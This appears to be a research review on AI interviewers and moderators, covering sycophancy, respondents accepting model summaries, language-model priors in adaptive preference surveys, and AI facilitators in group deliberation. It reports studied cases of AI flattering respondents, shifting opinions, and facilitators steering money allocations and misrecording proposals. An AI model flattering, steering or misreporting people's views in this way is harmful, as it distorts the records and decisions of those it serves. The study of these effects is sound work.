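A sycophantic model can also shift people's views. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. A version with no assigned position was sycophantic in 98% of conversations. Compared with people who only recorded their own views, those who talked to this version moved 0.37 points on an 11-point scale towards saying that feminism had not gone far enough.

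Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy and opinion change, although sycophantic conversations felt more pleasant and persuasive. The test was weak because few conversations lacked sycophancy. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.4 points, so sycophancy could have had an effect as large as the whole shift in opinion.

### Praise instead of a probe

Suppose the hospital consultant had given a narrower range for the recovery time. She says, "Between 5 and 30 days. I've seen three of these, so I'm fairly sure." The interviewer replies, "That's a very well-grounded range, and your experience really shows. What's your best guess?" She says 12 days, and the interviewer goes on to the next question.

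The compliment signals that a confident answer is welcome, which may strengthen the ordinary wish to make a good impression. It also makes revising her answer awkward, because if she now remembers that one of the three recoveries took ten weeks, she has to contradict an interviewer that has just praised her judgement. Her range may be far too narrow, and nothing in the conversation has tested it.

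A neutral interviewer could say, "Thank you. I've written down 5 to 30 days, based on the three recoveries you saw. Suppose a recovery took longer than 30 days. What would be the most likely reason?" After the expert answers, the interviewer could ask the same about a recovery of less than 5 days, then ask whether she wants to change either figure or keep both. These questions test both ends of her range and introduce no new anchor, since they use only her own numbers.

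Some systems are designed to praise answers. *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (2026) describes one that gives a short affirmative reply after each answer. When a participant said that AI might one day take over jobs, it replied, "That's a valid concern about job displacement." Calling the concern "valid" judges the participant's opinion. The paper nonetheless reports no errors of tone in 41 interviews and treats this as a sign of reliability.

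Researchers disagree on whether such remarks are a fault. *SparkMe* would count them as leading. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a test environment for AI interviewers, has separate automatic checks for leading questions and rapport-building statements, and it lists affirmation and encouragement under rapport. None of these studies measured whether a compliment narrows an expert's range, so that part of the argument is an inference.

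### Saying yes to the model's version

Later, the consultant says, "A lot depends on the records supplier. If they're slow, everything's slow." The interviewer replies, "So your main worry is that the supplier doesn't have good backups. Is that right?" The consultant, who has a meeting in five minutes, says, "Yes, more or less."

The record now lists the supplier's backups as her main reason for expecting a long outage. Her real reason was that an attack on the supplier would affect dozens of hospitals at once, and this hospital would have to wait its turn. The health authority might therefore pay for better backups, which wouldn't shorten the wait.

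In a neutral version, the interviewer says, "You said that if the supplier is slow, everything is slow. What might make it slow?" The expert describes a queue of hospitals. The interviewer then says, "I've written that the supplier may be slow because many hospitals would need it at once. What did I get wrong or leave out?"

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, measured how readily people accept a model's reading of their answers. In July 2024, about 1,800 American adults took a survey in a chat window. It asked about the country's most important problem, the economy, their main news source and their job. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups:

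- The control group got no follow-up questions and answered some questions by choosing from a list.
- The confirmation group answered in their own words. The model put each answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly.
- The elaboration group also answered in their own words. The model asked for more detail, or for a clearer answer if the first one seemed irrelevant.

The model came from the GPT-3 family, so it was already old at the time. Judged by the respondents' own replies, the share of answers it handled correctly ranged from 66% for the question about news sources to 96% for the question about whether the economy was doing well or badly. Three human coders checked a sample of 100 answers per question and put the share between 71% and 91%. These figures include answers for which the model found no category, while the table covers only those for which it proposed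 one.

| Question | Respondents accepted the model's category | Coders agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Economy, good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Economy, reasons | 96% | 67% |
| Main news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Suppose the coders were right about people's reasons for their view of the economy. Then 67 of every 100 categories the model proposed were correct and 33 were wrong. Respondents accepted 96, so they accepted at least 29 of the wrong ones. Asking "Is that correct?" and dropping the rejected categories would have raised the share of correct categories from 67% to at most 70%.

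Barari and colleagues attribute these false positives to acquiescence, and partly to the model's tendency to choose a category when none clearly fitted. They note that coders put 10 to 40% of answers under "None of the above", while respondents chose that option less than 5% of the time.

Acquiescence probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The questionnaire in the appendix to *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* shows that respondents were usually asked whether their answer was "generally" about a topic, so they could reasonably accept a category that didn't fit exactly. They saw "None of the above" only if the model had found no category or they had already rejected its suggestion. Respondents also know what they meant, which a coder has to guess from a few words. For occupations, though, coders may be the better judges because they know the official classification.

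The errors had a limited effect on the survey's overall results. The confirmed categories were about as common as they were in the other groups, and people who rejected the model's suggestion often picked a similar category. In a small expert panel, though, a single misread reason can change the summary that the other experts see.

### Richer answers at a small cost

In the elaboration group, the model asked nearly everyone a follow-up question. Across the two opinion questions, the follow-ups raised the share of specific answers by about 50 percentage points and the share that gave reasons by about 35. The control group had no follow-up, so a fixed "Can you tell me more?" might have worked just as well. Some of the model's follow-ups began with "That's interesting", a mild form of the praise a neutral interviewer would avoid.

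More people quit when they got follow-ups. In each group 601 people finished, while 43 dropped out of the control group, 64 out of the confirmation group and 88 out of the elaboration group. The median interview lasted 2.4, 3.3 and 4.5 minutes, respectively. Those who finished the elaboration version found it slightly harder, more frustrating and less satisfying; each rating differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

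Confirmation questions didn't affect these ratings. People can answer yes without thinking, which makes the question painless but also makes it a poor check.

### The risk of overcorrecting

An organiser might try to counter sycophancy by telling the model to challenge people. Naveed and Fain tested a similar instruction with 200 Americans, who discussed three policy proposals with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one version to point out flaws in people's reasoning while remaining respectful. Participants rated this version 3.7 out of 5 for both respect and trust. The most sycophantic version scored 4.5 for respect, and the ordinary model scored 4.3 for trust.

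People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the critical version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. However, the average change in confidence didn't differ clearly between versions, and confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the most sycophantic version. So the experiment doesn't show that people steadily become more doubtful as the model agrees with them less.

The critical version also moved people 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposals than the ordinary model did. All three proposals called for change, such as a ban on single-use plastics, and a model that looks for problems may have found more of them in a new policy than in the status quo. An instruction to challenge everybody equally can therefore still favour one side.

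Organisers can't rely on respondents' complaints to identify sycophantic interviewers. In the experiments on political topics, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, so respondents would report the interviewers that challenged them instead.

Experts usually give ranges that are too narrow, so some loss of confidence would often be welcome. But an expert who tends to agree may be swayed by criticism as readily as by praise, and may widen a good range just to satisfy the interviewer. The interviewer should therefore make it easy both to keep an answer and to change it.

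Rapport doesn't seem to require much flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic model slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary model. Yu and Rau found in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) that trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point and then fell. Removing all warmth could still be a mistake, since *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people who saw a chatbot as sycophantic also tended to see it as empathetic. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether their participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it.

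Restating what someone said may be a better way to show attention. The students Zhang and colleagues interviewed felt that the model was listening when it paraphrased their specific points, but not when it made generic remarks. However, a respondent may accept a paraphrase that is wrong, so it is safer to repeat the person's own words.

### Three alternatives and the evidence for them

| Technique | Example | Main risk | Evidence |
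|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral acknowledgement | "Thank you. I've noted 5 to 30 days." | The interviewer may seem cold | Used in AI interviews, but not compared directly with praise |
| Asking for the strongest counter-reason | "What's the best reason to think this range is wrong?" | The expert may doubt a good answer | Mixed results, none from an AI interviewing experts |
| Open read-back | "What did I get wrong or leave out?" | A hurried expert can still say "nothing" | Untested; Barari and colleagues tested yes-or-no confirmation |

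Neutral acknowledgement is the easiest option to adopt. *AI Conversational Interviewing* prompted the model to stay neutral and listen actively, but didn't compare this prompt with one that allowed praise. A neutral reply also doesn't challenge an expert who gives a narrow range, so the interviewer needs to follow it with a probing question.

An interviewer can probe an expert's answer by asking for a reason against it. Considering the opposite counteracted an anchor in the price experiment that Mussweiler and colleagues cite, but the students in Baker and colleagues' experiment stayed badly overconfident after a similar request. That experiment didn't test the request separately, so the request may have helped a little. An interviewer who asks for the strongest reason on each side is less likely to push every expert in the same direction.

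The case for open read-back is based on logic. When the interviewer asks "Is that right?", the easiest reply is to agree. Asking "What did I get wrong?" implies that there is something to correct, which slightly encourages the expert to find fault, but that is probably better than letting a false summary go into the record.

Barari and colleagues suggest another remedy, which they haven't tested, of showing the respondent a list of categories with the model's choice already marked. This makes the alternatives visible, but many people would probably keep the marked option. A list with nothing marked would avoid that, as would asking the expert to summarise her own reasons before the model does.

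Organisers could easily compare the two forms of read-back. They could plant a small mistake in each summary, ask half the respondents "Is that right?" and the other half "What did I get wrong?", and count how many in each group notice it. They would then have to tell everyone about the mistake and correct the record.

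## Preference surveys in which the model chooses the questions

Most preference surveys ask everyone the same questions. An adaptive survey chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers, so if someone has just refused to pay 20 francs for a faster train, it doesn't need to ask whether she would pay 60. But the survey has to start from some assumption about her. If a language model supplies that assumption, the model can influence the result before she has answered anything.

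### Guess, ask, update, repeat

Suppose a railway company wants to know how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. Its program starts with a probability distribution over possible amounts. It calculates which question should reveal the most about her, asks it, updates the distribution based on her answer, and repeats until time runs out or further questions would reveal little.

To update, the program needs a rule that connects what she values to what she chooses. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the rule gives probabilities. The usual one for two options is the logistic rule:

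probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

U_A and U_B are utilities, numbers that represent how much she values each option. If they are equal, she picks A half the time. If U_A is greater by 1, she picks A 73% of the time, and if it is greater by 3, she picks A 95% of the time.

In this example, she can pay 30 francs more for a train that is an hour faster, and 10 francs are worth one unit of utility to her. If she values the hour at 40 francs, the faster train's utility is one unit higher and she takes it with probability 0.73. If she values the hour at 20 francs, its utility is one unit lower and the probability is 0.27.

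Information gain measures how much an answer reduces the program's uncertainty. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Before the answer is known, the program calculates a question's expected gain by averaging the gain over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each is. *Active Inference with People* (2026) describes the standard strategy as choosing the question with the highest expected gain at every step.

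Suppose the program assigns equal probability to 20 and 40 francs. After she answers a question at 30 francs, one of the two will have a probability of 73%. This leaves 0.84 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, a gain of 0.16 bits. A question at 80 francs would gain only about 0.005 bits, because she would almost certainly refuse in either case.

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) combined this method with GPT-4 in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* and tested it on about 40 people per version. GPT-4 listed ten features that might affect which news articles someone wants to read, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by importance. A statistical program then searched all possible paired choices for the most informative one, and GPT-4 turned it into a plain question with two example articles. After five minutes of questions, people chose between real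 articles in 15 new pairs.

The program's questions were more useful than paired questions that GPT-4 picked without it. The program also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. But open-ended questions, which this formula can't rank, gave GPT-4 far more information than paired choices did.

Adaptive questioning saves effort only if its assumptions roughly hold. A program might assume that people add up points for each feature of a journey, when a traveller actually rules out any journey with a change of trains and only then compares prices. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who used a different kind of rule from the one the program assumed, or who changed their preferences partway through. Adaptive questions still beat random ones when the departures from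 the assumptions were small, but did no better, and sometimes worse, when they were large. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) also found that a wrong model can bias the results of adaptive designs, and that the bias is smaller for models that assume noisier answers.

### How the starting guess can decide the result

Suppose a language model guesses that the traveller would pay 40 francs to save an hour, with a standard deviation of 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she states amounts instead of choosing between trains. Her four answers average 20 francs, each with a standard deviation of 20 because she isn't sure.

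The program weights each piece of evidence by one divided by its variance. The guess gets a weight of 1/100. Each answer gets 1/400, so the four together also get 1/100:

estimate = (40 × 1/100 + 20 × 4/400) / (1/100 + 4/400) = 30

If the model is overconfident and states a standard deviation of 5, its guess gets a weight of 1/25, four times that of all her answers combined. The estimate becomes 36, and the program's 95% range is about 27 to 45, which excludes the average of her answers. She would have to give 16 answers averaging 20 francs to bring the estimate down to 30.

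A stopping rule can make this worse. *VISTA* (2026), for example, decides when to stop questioning each person based on how much it has learned. Suppose our program stops once its standard deviation is 5 or lower. It needs 12 answers if it starts at 10, but if it starts at 5, it asks nothing and records the model's guess as her preference.

When someone has given only a few uncertain answers, a good starting guess with a realistic margin of error improves the estimate. But the guess influences the estimate through the calculation, so an observer who read the transcript would find no leading question or slanted summary.

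### What a model's guess is worth

In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) tested a model's guesses against real choices from seven existing datasets. They gave Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, a description of the task, and it estimated trade-offs such as the value of an hour's travel. In one version they also gave it facts about the person, such as age and income. A program turned the estimates into a starting distribution whose width the researchers had fixed. The study replayed recorded choices, so it did not test the selection of questions.

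The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly before it had seen any of the person's own choices. The last column is for a statistical model that was fitted to hundreds of other people's choices and also used the facts about the person.

| Choices about | No information | Model knows the task | Model also knows the person | Fitted to other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
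| Swiss intercity travel | 26 | 56 | 63 | 70 |
| London trips | 22 | 47 | 62 | 78 |
| Cars, United States | 34 | 57 | 52 | 64 |
| Cars, China | 36 | 45 | 44 | 50 |
| Electric or petrol cars | 49 | 56 | 54 | 66 |
| Beer | 35 | 41 | 48 | 54 |
| Credit cards | 51 | 66 | 63 | 75 |

On average, information about the task raised accuracy by 16 points, and information about the person raised it by fewer than 3. Facts about the person lowered accuracy in four of the seven datasets. They helped most with the London trips, probably because they included whether the person had a driving licence and a car in the household. The gains on the two travel datasets are slightly overstated, because the method with no information did worse than chance there.

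Arcanjo and colleagues also asked how many other people a company would have to survey before the fitted statistical model beat the language model's guess. The fitted model needed data from about 6 to 40 people to do better on log-loss, a score that penalises confident wrong predictions. It needed at most about 6 to do better on the share of correct predictions, except for beer, where it needed about 65. So the guess is useful for a product's first few customers, but a company that can survey a hundred people has little need of it.

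The model also gave far too narrow a plausible range around each trade-off in the Swiss data. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the program learned from people's choices as fast as it did with the fixed width. If the right standard deviation for our traveller were 10 francs, one 16 times too small would be about 0.6, and her four answers would move the estimate only from 40 to 39.9.

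AutoElicit, a system by Capstick and colleagues, uses the standard deviations the model outputs. On six of the seven datasets, it had worse log-loss than starting with no information. Its guesses also differed in other ways, so overconfidence may not be the only cause.

A model's guesses may also be inconsistent with each other. If it judges that someone would pay 50 francs for one item and 30 for another, it should also judge that she would be indifferent between the first item and the second plus 20 francs. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared such answers in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. A program that asks the model about each trade-off only once would never reveal the conflict.

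### Learning preferences through conversation

A language model can also ask people directly what they like, without the statistics. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do this with 388 participants. The topics were which articles people wanted to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes, then predicted their answers to new cases. In most comparisons, it predicted better after asking questions than after reading a paragraph people had written about their preferences. People generally found answering the questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph.

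Some later work replaced the respondents with models. *TO-GATE* (2025) trained a model to ask better questions and tested it on simulated users, but acknowledged that real people might behave differently. Two studies from 2026 used people and had less encouraging results.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, interviewed homeowners about windows and doors. By random assignment, 139 people talked to GPT-5.1, which asked follow-up questions, and 154 recorded one answer to each of four fixed questions. The AI interviews covered more themes in more depth, and for the same budget they uncovered more customer needs than the fixed questions or professional interviewers did. All participants also rated real advertisements, and another model tried to predict each person's ratings. Its predictions were no more accurate when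 based on an AI interview than when based on answers to the fixed questions.

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), 46 adults had a typed interview with a model for about an hour. They answered ten broad questions about their lives and values, then three to five follow-ups tailored to their answers. They then responded to 25 dilemmas that had no correct answer, and GPT-5 predicted their choices. Its predictions were right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% of the time with no information about the person. Predicting the most common choice among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time.

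Twenty-six of the participants also answered four fixed follow-up questions. Predictions based on these were about as accurate (39.4%) as those based on the tailored questions (40.2%).

To find out why GPT-5 failed, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, Claude found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. People had described their fears and values in general terms, which rarely show what someone would choose in a particular dilemma. In a separate check, Claude read the transcripts without seeing anyone's choices. Where it found relevant evidence, the option that evidence favoured matched the person's choice only 35% of the time. Predicting the majority's choice would have been right in 48% of the same cases.

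The sample was small, and no human checked the labels, though labels from another company's model largely matched them. The results don't rule out a benefit of up to about three percentage points. The interviewer also wasn't preparing for these dilemmas, whereas the questions in Handa and colleagues' experiment closely resembled the choices they were meant to predict. This could explain why adaptive questions helped in that experiment but not in this one. Su and colleagues therefore suggest asking about concrete trade-offs and past behaviour. Their fixed follow-ups already did this to some extent without improving the predictions, so the suggestion still needs a test.

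### Is there a fixed answer to find?

The example of the traveller assumed that she already placed a definite value on an hour and that the program had to find it. Many psychologists doubt that people have such values before somebody asks. If she has never thought about what an hour is worth, she may put an answer together from whatever comes to mind, as in Zaller's account of political opinions. *I Want It That Way* (2023) reports a comparison in which preferences are more like architecture than archaeology, meaning that people construct them more than they uncover them.

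Preference reversals are one piece of evidence. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people sometimes choose A over B directly but give B the higher value on a numerical scale. In those cases, a survey that offers choices and one that asks for numbers would rank the same options in opposite orders, and it isn't obvious which ranking is the person's real one. The shifts that question wording can cause, described in an earlier section, are further evidence.

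Choosing can also change what people value. *I Want It That Way* describes research in which people came to care more about the features of the option they had chosen and less about those of the one they had rejected. This matters especially for adaptive surveys. If the first question leads the traveller to choose speed over price, she may value speed more from then on. Another traveller with the same initial leanings might get a different first question and end up valuing speed differently. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that eliciting preferences is an intervention in how they form. If so, asking more questions won't necessarily bring the program closer to a value that existed before the survey.

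The argument shows that a single answer can be fragile, but there may still be a preference to measure. The traveller has a weak preference for the faster train if she picks it in three out of four wordings, and a strong one if she picks it in every wording and at several prices.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. The same cases came up in as many as ten sessions over two weeks, with the layout shuffled so that people were less likely to recognise them. In the larger experiment, with 82 participants, people departed from their usual choice less than 1% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the case, and 12 to 14% of the time when the case was controversial, still far below the 40% or so expected from coin flips. A survey that asked only once would therefore have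 recorded a fair number of answers to the controversial cases that the person usually didn't give. Choices were less stable when people found them difficult or took longer over them, which suggests that a program could identify the questions worth repeating.

Other preferences are less stable. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered the same questions two weeks apart. They gave the same answer to 80% of items from a general social survey but made the same choice in only 53% of economic games. Simulations based on their interviews, run twice on Claude Opus 5.5, repeated 96% of their survey answers and 89% of their game choices. A simulation can therefore make a person's preferences look much more stable than they are.

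Researchers can also test whether a preference stays the same after reflection. They might tell the traveller that her answers imply paying 30 francs to save an hour, let her consider what that would cost over a year, and ask a week later whether she stands by it. Or they can compare her answers with the tickets she later buys. One participant in Li and colleagues' study failed a simple version of this last test when they wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

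*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who learn more about what they want from people whose values really change. Reflection doesn't settle every case, because when someone's values have changed, it is still unclear whether a system should serve the old values or the new ones.

### Misreading a person and changing a person

A preference can pass all these tests even if the interview created it. If the traveller decided during the survey how much an hour is worth to her and has kept that view, she will give the same answer however the question is worded and buy tickets consistent with it. Organisers therefore need to distinguish between recording her current preference incorrectly and causing her to prefer something she otherwise wouldn't.

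Both errors can come from the same starting guess. Suppose that before the survey the traveller would have paid 20 francs. Because the model guessed 40, the program asks about prices around 40, and these act as anchors. If they pull her a fifth of the way, she would now pay 24 francs, and her four answers average 24. With the overconfident standard deviation of 5, the program records about 37, which is 17 francs above her original price. Anchoring accounts for 4 of those francs, and misreading her answers accounts for the other 13. Giving the model's guess a more realistic standard deviation of 10 would cut the misreading to 8 francs, but the 4 francs from anchoring would remain.

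Researchers can check whether a model has misread people's preferences by comparing its predictions with people's own choices, as Deng and colleagues and Su and colleagues did. To check whether the interview changed those preferences, they need a comparison with people who had a different interview or none. Li and colleagues made this comparison and found that people whom GPT-4 had questioned answered the new cases much like people who had only written a paragraph. This is mildly reassuring, but each group had only 20 to 30 people, so a shift of ten percentage points on any one case could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparison also used group averages, in which changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

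Asking people whether they feel well represented doesn't reliably detect either error. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), a model interviewed people about their values and 89% felt well represented by the process, but this measures satisfaction, not accuracy. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a bot for a month and then looked at the values a model had inferred from the chats. The inferences matched their questionnaire answers only moderately, and tended to overstate how much they valued independence and understate how much they valued tradition. Thirteen of the 20 still left convinced that AI can understand human values.

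In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) found a similar gap when 12 people in the UK helped build AI agents to represent them in decisions about home energy. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well, and some felt that it expressed their preferences better than they could. When Fell gave the people and their agents the same new scenarios, their answers matched only some of the time, and the agents were more decisive and more alike than the people. Fell points out that few people have settled views on home energy, so it is hard to tell whether an agent is representing a preference or helping to form it.

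This means one error can turn into the other. If a model wrongly tells someone that she cares more about convenience than cost, and she finds the description flattering or plausible, she may start to choose accordingly, which would make the record correct because she had changed to fit it.

Some changes in preference are welcome. If a question leads the traveller to find out that the slow train often misses its connection, few people would object to her valuing the fast one more, but most would object if she did so only because the program opened with a price of 40 francs. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar line between permissible change and manipulation, and stresses that people have preferences about how their preferences change. An organiser could ask about these before the survey starts, for instance whether the respondent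 wants to hear relevant facts during the survey or only to report what she thinks now.

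## AI moderators in group deliberation

A moderator's slanted question or summary can move a whole group, rather than just one person's answer as in a one-to-one interview, because everyone sees it and then reacts to everyone else's reaction. Researchers have tested language models as moderators in groups of three to five people, and simpler automated moderators in groups of about ten. The participants were members of the public, and no group had to estimate an uncertain quantity.

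### Live moderation and drafting between rounds

A moderator allots turns, asks questions, summarises what people have said and sometimes drafts a statement for the group to approve. The first three usually happen live, so the moderator has to decide when to speak and to whom, as well as what to say. Drafting can wait until the round is over and everyone has written their contribution privately. The model then reads all the contributions and gives the group one text.

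*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes how a live AI moderator decides whether to speak and what to say. As the conversation develops, the model fills in a form in which it explains its reasoning, counts the messages since it last spoke, rates how far the group agrees, decides whether to respond and writes the message. One version must also choose from a list of six problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons. The instructions tell the model to stay silent if unsure.

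Moderating live and drafting statements between rounds carry different risks. Between rounds, a program can compare dozens of drafts before anyone sees one, whereas a live message appears within seconds. But participants can correct a live moderator straight away, while a statement drafted between rounds already looks finished when they see it.

### Automated moderators in deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, participants meet in small moderated groups between two questionnaires to discuss proposals and choose questions for a panel of experts. The Stanford University researchers who run these polls hoped to have hundreds of thousands of groups talking at once. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, they soon realised that they couldn't train enough human moderators.

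In *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023) describe their video platform, which runs without a human moderator. People join a queue and speak for up to 45 seconds at a time (*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*). The software nudges those who are quiet, intervenes when someone is uncivil and takes the group through an agenda with arguments for and against each proposal. The group can vote on whether it has discussed a proposal enough. Most of this doesn't need a language model, and none of it involves summarising people's views, so the software has few ways to favour one side. It still has some, since a neutral rule about turns changed the result of one vote in Spada and Vreeland's classroom experiment.

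In 2021, 962 Americans used the platform to discuss climate and energy in 104 groups. Their answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. Another 661 people answered the questionnaires without deliberating, which helps to separate the effect of the event from that of the news. But no group had a human moderator, so the results don't show how much of the change came from the moderator rather than the briefing, the experts or the other participants.

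Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* describes a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned 671 people to discuss drug policy and fuel prices in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with an automated moderator. Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament* reports that opinion moved towards a more liberal drug policy and more sustainable fuel pricing in all three settings. The size of the changes differed slightly, but Herne and Grönlund conclude that the setting made no difference overall.

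This is the best evidence that an automated timekeeper can replace a human moderator without changing the direction in which opinions shift. But each setting had only about 22 groups of roughly ten people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. All participants also received the same briefing material and could question experts, which would tend to shift opinions the same way in all three settings, whoever moderated.

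### Getting people to share what they know

Besides keeping time, a language model can identify a member who hasn't commented on the topic and prompt them for their view. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps groups in which each member knows something the others don't. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, groups chose a city for an imaginary sporting event.

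The task is called a hidden profile. The group had to choose among three cities described by 30 facts. With good facts counted as +1 and bad ones as −1, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up scored 2. But each of the five members saw only some of the facts, chosen so that the runner-up looked best to every member. To find the best city, they had to pool their facts and give up the choice they had all started with.

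The researchers randomly assigned 281 groups to have no facilitator, a single message encouraging everyone to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitator was a sixth participant recruited in the same way as the others, not a professional. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Neither facilitator had any information about the cities.

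| | No facilitator | One message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no facilitator | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose mentioned facts favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

GPT-4o got groups to mention more facts than any of the alternatives did, without making them send more messages. It probably did this by calling on individual members, whom it addressed in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some participants found this useful, and others felt singled out.

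The decisions did not improve. The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance, and a rough calculation puts the effect of GPT-4o anywhere from 23 percentage points worse than no facilitator to 6 points better. The facts shared in discussion favoured the best city in 63% of the GPT-4o groups, but only 23% of the groups chose it. Alsobay and colleagues found that choices depended more on what people had said about the runner-up, the city everyone had liked at the start, than on what they had said about the other cities. This is likely because members interpreted new facts in light of their first impressions.

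In 254 of the 281 groups, all members agreed on which city their group had chosen, though only about a quarter of all groups had chosen the best one.

### Dividing $7,200 among charities

Parisi and colleagues studied a task with no right answer, in which 879 people in groups of three divided real money among charities. Each group had three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members first divided the budget privately, then discussed it by text for five minutes, then divided it privately again. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the final answers. They gave more weight to groups whose members agreed more closely, and participants knew this, so they had a reason to agree.

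The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, using the same short prompt for all three. Each group had a different model in each round. The second study, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies against having no facilitator. The summarising facilitator restated views and pointed out common ground. The principles-based facilitator looked for six listed problems and mostly asked questions.

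| Second study, average per round | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement (scale of 0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three participants | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
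| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitation strategy significantly increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, because at least half the rounds without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement. Facilitation also did not make participation more equal. It slightly reduced the number of messages people sent, and the summarising facilitator wrote more than all three participants combined.

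Most participants still preferred having a facilitator. In the first study, they preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Haiku, although those two models each wrote 500 to 600 words in a five-minute round, compared with about 100 to 120 from the three participants combined. Agreement rose least in the groups with GPT-5 mini, but the differences between models could be due to chance.

Parisi and colleagues call one of their findings an "illusion of inclusion". When people explained why they preferred a facilitator, 196 mentioned inclusivity, saying for instance that it made sure everyone was heard. Measured shares of the conversation don't support this. The evidence that people *felt* more included is also mixed, because when asked directly after each round, they felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one. The paper also reports greater trust in the process, although none of the survey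 questions in its appendix are about trust.

Counting messages is a crude test of inclusion because a member who sends only one message may have more influence than the count suggests if the facilitator restates it fairly. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much each person's first answer affected the group's final one.

### Did the facilitator steer the money?

The most worrying result was that the average share given to the Global Fund for Women, one of the nine charities, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. An equal split would give each charity in a round 33%, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an equal share. Agreement didn't change significantly, so organisers who measured only agreement would have missed this.

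Drawing on transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that AI facilitators turn outlying proposals into anchors. When someone mentions an unusual split, the model repeats it in a summary, and the group starts to treat it as a serious option. In one transcript, three participants were dividing money between two animal charities and one for orphans. Bear wanted 40/40/20, with the 20% going to the orphans' charity. Alligator had chosen 50/50/0 but offered to change it. Gemini, the facilitator, restated both splits, and Bear said that 50/50/0 would be fine too. Gemini then described this as Bear's suggestion and kept asking for confirmation until all three had agreed to give the orphans nothing. However, all three had favoured animals from the start, and Gemini twice invited them to argue for giving the orphans something.

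In another transcript, GPT-5 mini opened with three splits of its own, and Llama picked one. The model then averaged the proposals it had received and asked everyone to accept the result. When Llama accepted, the model counted that average as Llama's view in its next calculation, which gave the other person's numbers extra weight. Later Swan proposed 40-40-20 and said the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but the model recorded 40 for it. Its last proposal therefore gave that charity 21%, when the correct average was 14%, and the discussion ended four seconds later.

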